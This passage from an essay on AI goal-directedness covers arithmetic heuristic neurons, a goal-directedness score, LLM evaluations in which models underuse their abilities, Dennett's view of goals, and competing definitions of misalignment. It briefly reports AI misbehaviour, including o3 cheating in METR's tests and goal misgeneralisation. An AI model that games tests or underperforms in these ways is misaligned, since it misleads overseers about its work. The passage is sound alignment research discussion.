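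When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on sums that fitted that pattern fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on other sums. They also checked why the model gets some sums wrong. Those sums had more matching neurons on average than the ones it got right, but the neurons supported the correct answer slightly less.

"It tries to get sums right" summarises the model's answers fairly well, but explaining how the model produces them does not require any representation of that aim. An observer also could not use the aim to predict which sums the model will get wrong. They would have to add up the neurons' support for each answer.

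The rules may still be parts of something more orderly. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) suggests that a neuron that responds to answers with remainder 4 when divided by 5 may be tracking the last digit, which would be 4 or 9. A neuron that responds to answers between 200 and 290 may be tracking the higher digits. The evidence is preliminary. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compared the neurons that matter for sums written as symbols, as code and as word problems. The three sets overlapped most when limited to the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, so a fairly small core seems to serve all three forms.

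Simple parts can also together form a planner, as the extension kernels in the Sokoban network do. The arithmetic study can't show whether a model steers towards a result over many steps, because a short sum is a single step.

### Goals by degree

If some systems fall between a planner and a set of rules, one could ask how well a goal describes them instead of whether they have one. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores a goal by how much better it predicts a system's choices than chance does.

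In their example, a mouse starts between two squares, one of which contains cheese. The cheese is equally likely to be on either side, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. Let the utility *U* be +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. A mouse that pursues this goal with reliability β would choose action *d* with probability

*p*_β(*d*) = exp(β · *U*(*d*)) / Σ exp(β · *U*(*d*′))

where the sum runs over all the available actions. If β is 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more and more reliably. With *n* actions to choose from, the score is

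max_β E[log *p*_β(*d*) − log(1/*n*)]

where E is the average over what the mouse actually does. The best β is log 2, or about 0.69, because it makes the predicted chance of going towards the cheese 0.8. The average log-probability is then 0.8 · log 0.8 + 0.2 · log 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives log ½ = −0.69, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

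A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would score just as high, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a system a negative score instead. Optimal policies also score lower when the goal is easy. In one of their experiments, an agent had to reach a rewarded area of a grid, and the scores of the best policies fell as the area grew, because reaching a larger area was weaker evidence that the agent was trying to get there.

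The score applies only to the situations used to measure it. Suppose the cheese was always on the right in training and the mouse always goes right. In training, the goals "get the cheese" and "go right" both score 0.69. If the cheese then appears on either side equally often and the mouse keeps going right, the score for "get the cheese" falls to 0, while the score for "go right" stays at 0.69.

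The choice of goals to test matters too. Any system that never acts at random gets the maximum score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that scoring a language model against the text it writes wouldn't be very informative.

### Is the model trying?

A low score of this kind could mean that a system doesn't pursue the goal or that it is bad at pursuing it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing a model with its own abilities:

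(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements were noisy. To estimate what it was capable of, the researchers first had it measure single blocks as a separate task. Suppose random choices would give a 15 cm tower and full use of its abilities would give 18 cm. If the model built a 17 cm tower, it would score 2/3, because it achieved 2 cm of the possible 3 cm improvement over random choices.

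Most of the eight models tested in spring 2025 didn't fully use their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not nearly enough to close the gap between its ability and its performance.

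The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the models and not just one test. But every task involved stacking blocks, and the score covers only the goal in the prompt. A model trained to be brief might stop measuring early because it was also aiming for brevity.

### Whose goal is it?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to stop its hunger. Every description of its goal can be made more specific, and the mouse's past behaviour will often fit several of them. The calculations also quickly become intractable when several agents respond to one another.

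In their view, looking inside an AI system doesn't remove the difficulty, because different mechanisms can serve the same goal. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. A classifier trained to tell from the weights which task each network had learned did no better than chance.

I don't think this experiment supports much. It shows that two kinds of classifier couldn't read the task from raw weights, but researchers usually study what a network computes while it runs. The problem of specificity is more serious, because an observer always has to choose which goals to compare.

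### Patterns and parts

On one view, that choice doesn't make goals unreal. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule. Some groups of cells form "gliders", shapes that travel diagonally across the grid. The rule doesn't mention gliders, and no cell moves. Still, someone who tracks gliders can predict the grid with far less work than someone who updates every cell, at least until a glider hits something.

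Dennett holds that beliefs and desires are real in much the same way, because attributing them to a system describes its behaviour concisely and predicts it. If two attributions accounted equally well for everything a system did, no deeper fact would settle which was right.

This answers part of Rajcic and Søgaard's objection. Observers choose which goals to test, but not whether the predictions come true. The mouse's score of 0.19 is the same for everyone who uses the same actions and goal.

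A realist about goals holds that a system has a goal only if something inside it represents the goal and helps cause its actions. Mesa-objectives are goals in this sense, while a thermostat's "wish" for 20 degrees is probably just a convenient description. The realist can also distinguish between two systems that behave identically, which Dennett's view gives no reason to do.

Evidence for a goal of this kind is harder to find. When Arghal and colleagues used a probe to read a map of the grid from a language model's activations, the map's accuracy fell from about 75% before the model reasoned to 60% afterwards, just as it was about to act. A realist would have to find out whether the goal was still guiding the model's next step from somewhere the probe couldn't read.

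### What each view predicts in a new situation

The same model's behaviour with a useless key shows where the views differ. When the grid had a key but no door, the model still took a best available step 97.2% of the time, so "it wants to reach the goal square" is a good short description. Suppose the prompt now said that touching a key would end the game in failure.

Someone who treats the goal as a pattern would expect the model to keep heading for the square, but could predict little from its record about how it would respond to forbidden keys. They would have to watch and then revise the description. If researchers had found an internal goal that controlled the model's steps, they could expect the model to plan a route around the keys, as it does around walls, and to go somewhere else if they edited the goal. If the model instead has a rule that draws it towards keys, it might still walk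 into one, most likely where nothing else favours a different step.

Nobody has reported this test, and the model could well show a mixture. The realist's prediction goes furthest beyond past behaviour, but it also needs the most evidence, because researchers would have to show that the internal goal still controls the model's steps under the new rule.

### Misaligned goals or misaligned behaviour?

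Philosophers who write about AI risk also disagree about whether to define misalignment by a system's goals, its behaviour or the function it optimises. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) compares several definitions. Richard Ngo and Adam Bales call goals misaligned if they are "undesirable from a human perspective". Joe Carlsmith defines misaligned behaviour as unintended behaviour that arises from problems with a system's objectives. Leonard Dung calls a model aligned if its goals, its values or the function it optimises correspond to what its designers want, and misaligned otherwise.

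The same system can count as misaligned under one of these definitions but not another. The language model that always chose option A may have had no goal. If so, Ngo and Bales's definition doesn't apply to it, and neither does Carlsmith's, which requires an objective that has gone wrong. Read literally, Dung's definition would count the model as misaligned, because it has no goals that could correspond to its designers' wishes. An auditor who looked inside the model for a bad goal might find none, even though always choosing A could do harm.

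Thorstad treats misalignment as a matter of goals and says it comes in degrees. A system that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned, but not dangerously. Supporting fears of catastrophe would require showing something much stronger, such as that a system cares far too little about people losing control of their future.

Thorstad doubts that goal misgeneralisation will go that far in language models, partly because they understand so much about what people want. GPT-4o, for example, could explain why collecting keys and leaving the chests closed would be a mistake. But understanding a mistake doesn't ensure that a model avoids it, as o3's cheating in METR's tests showed.
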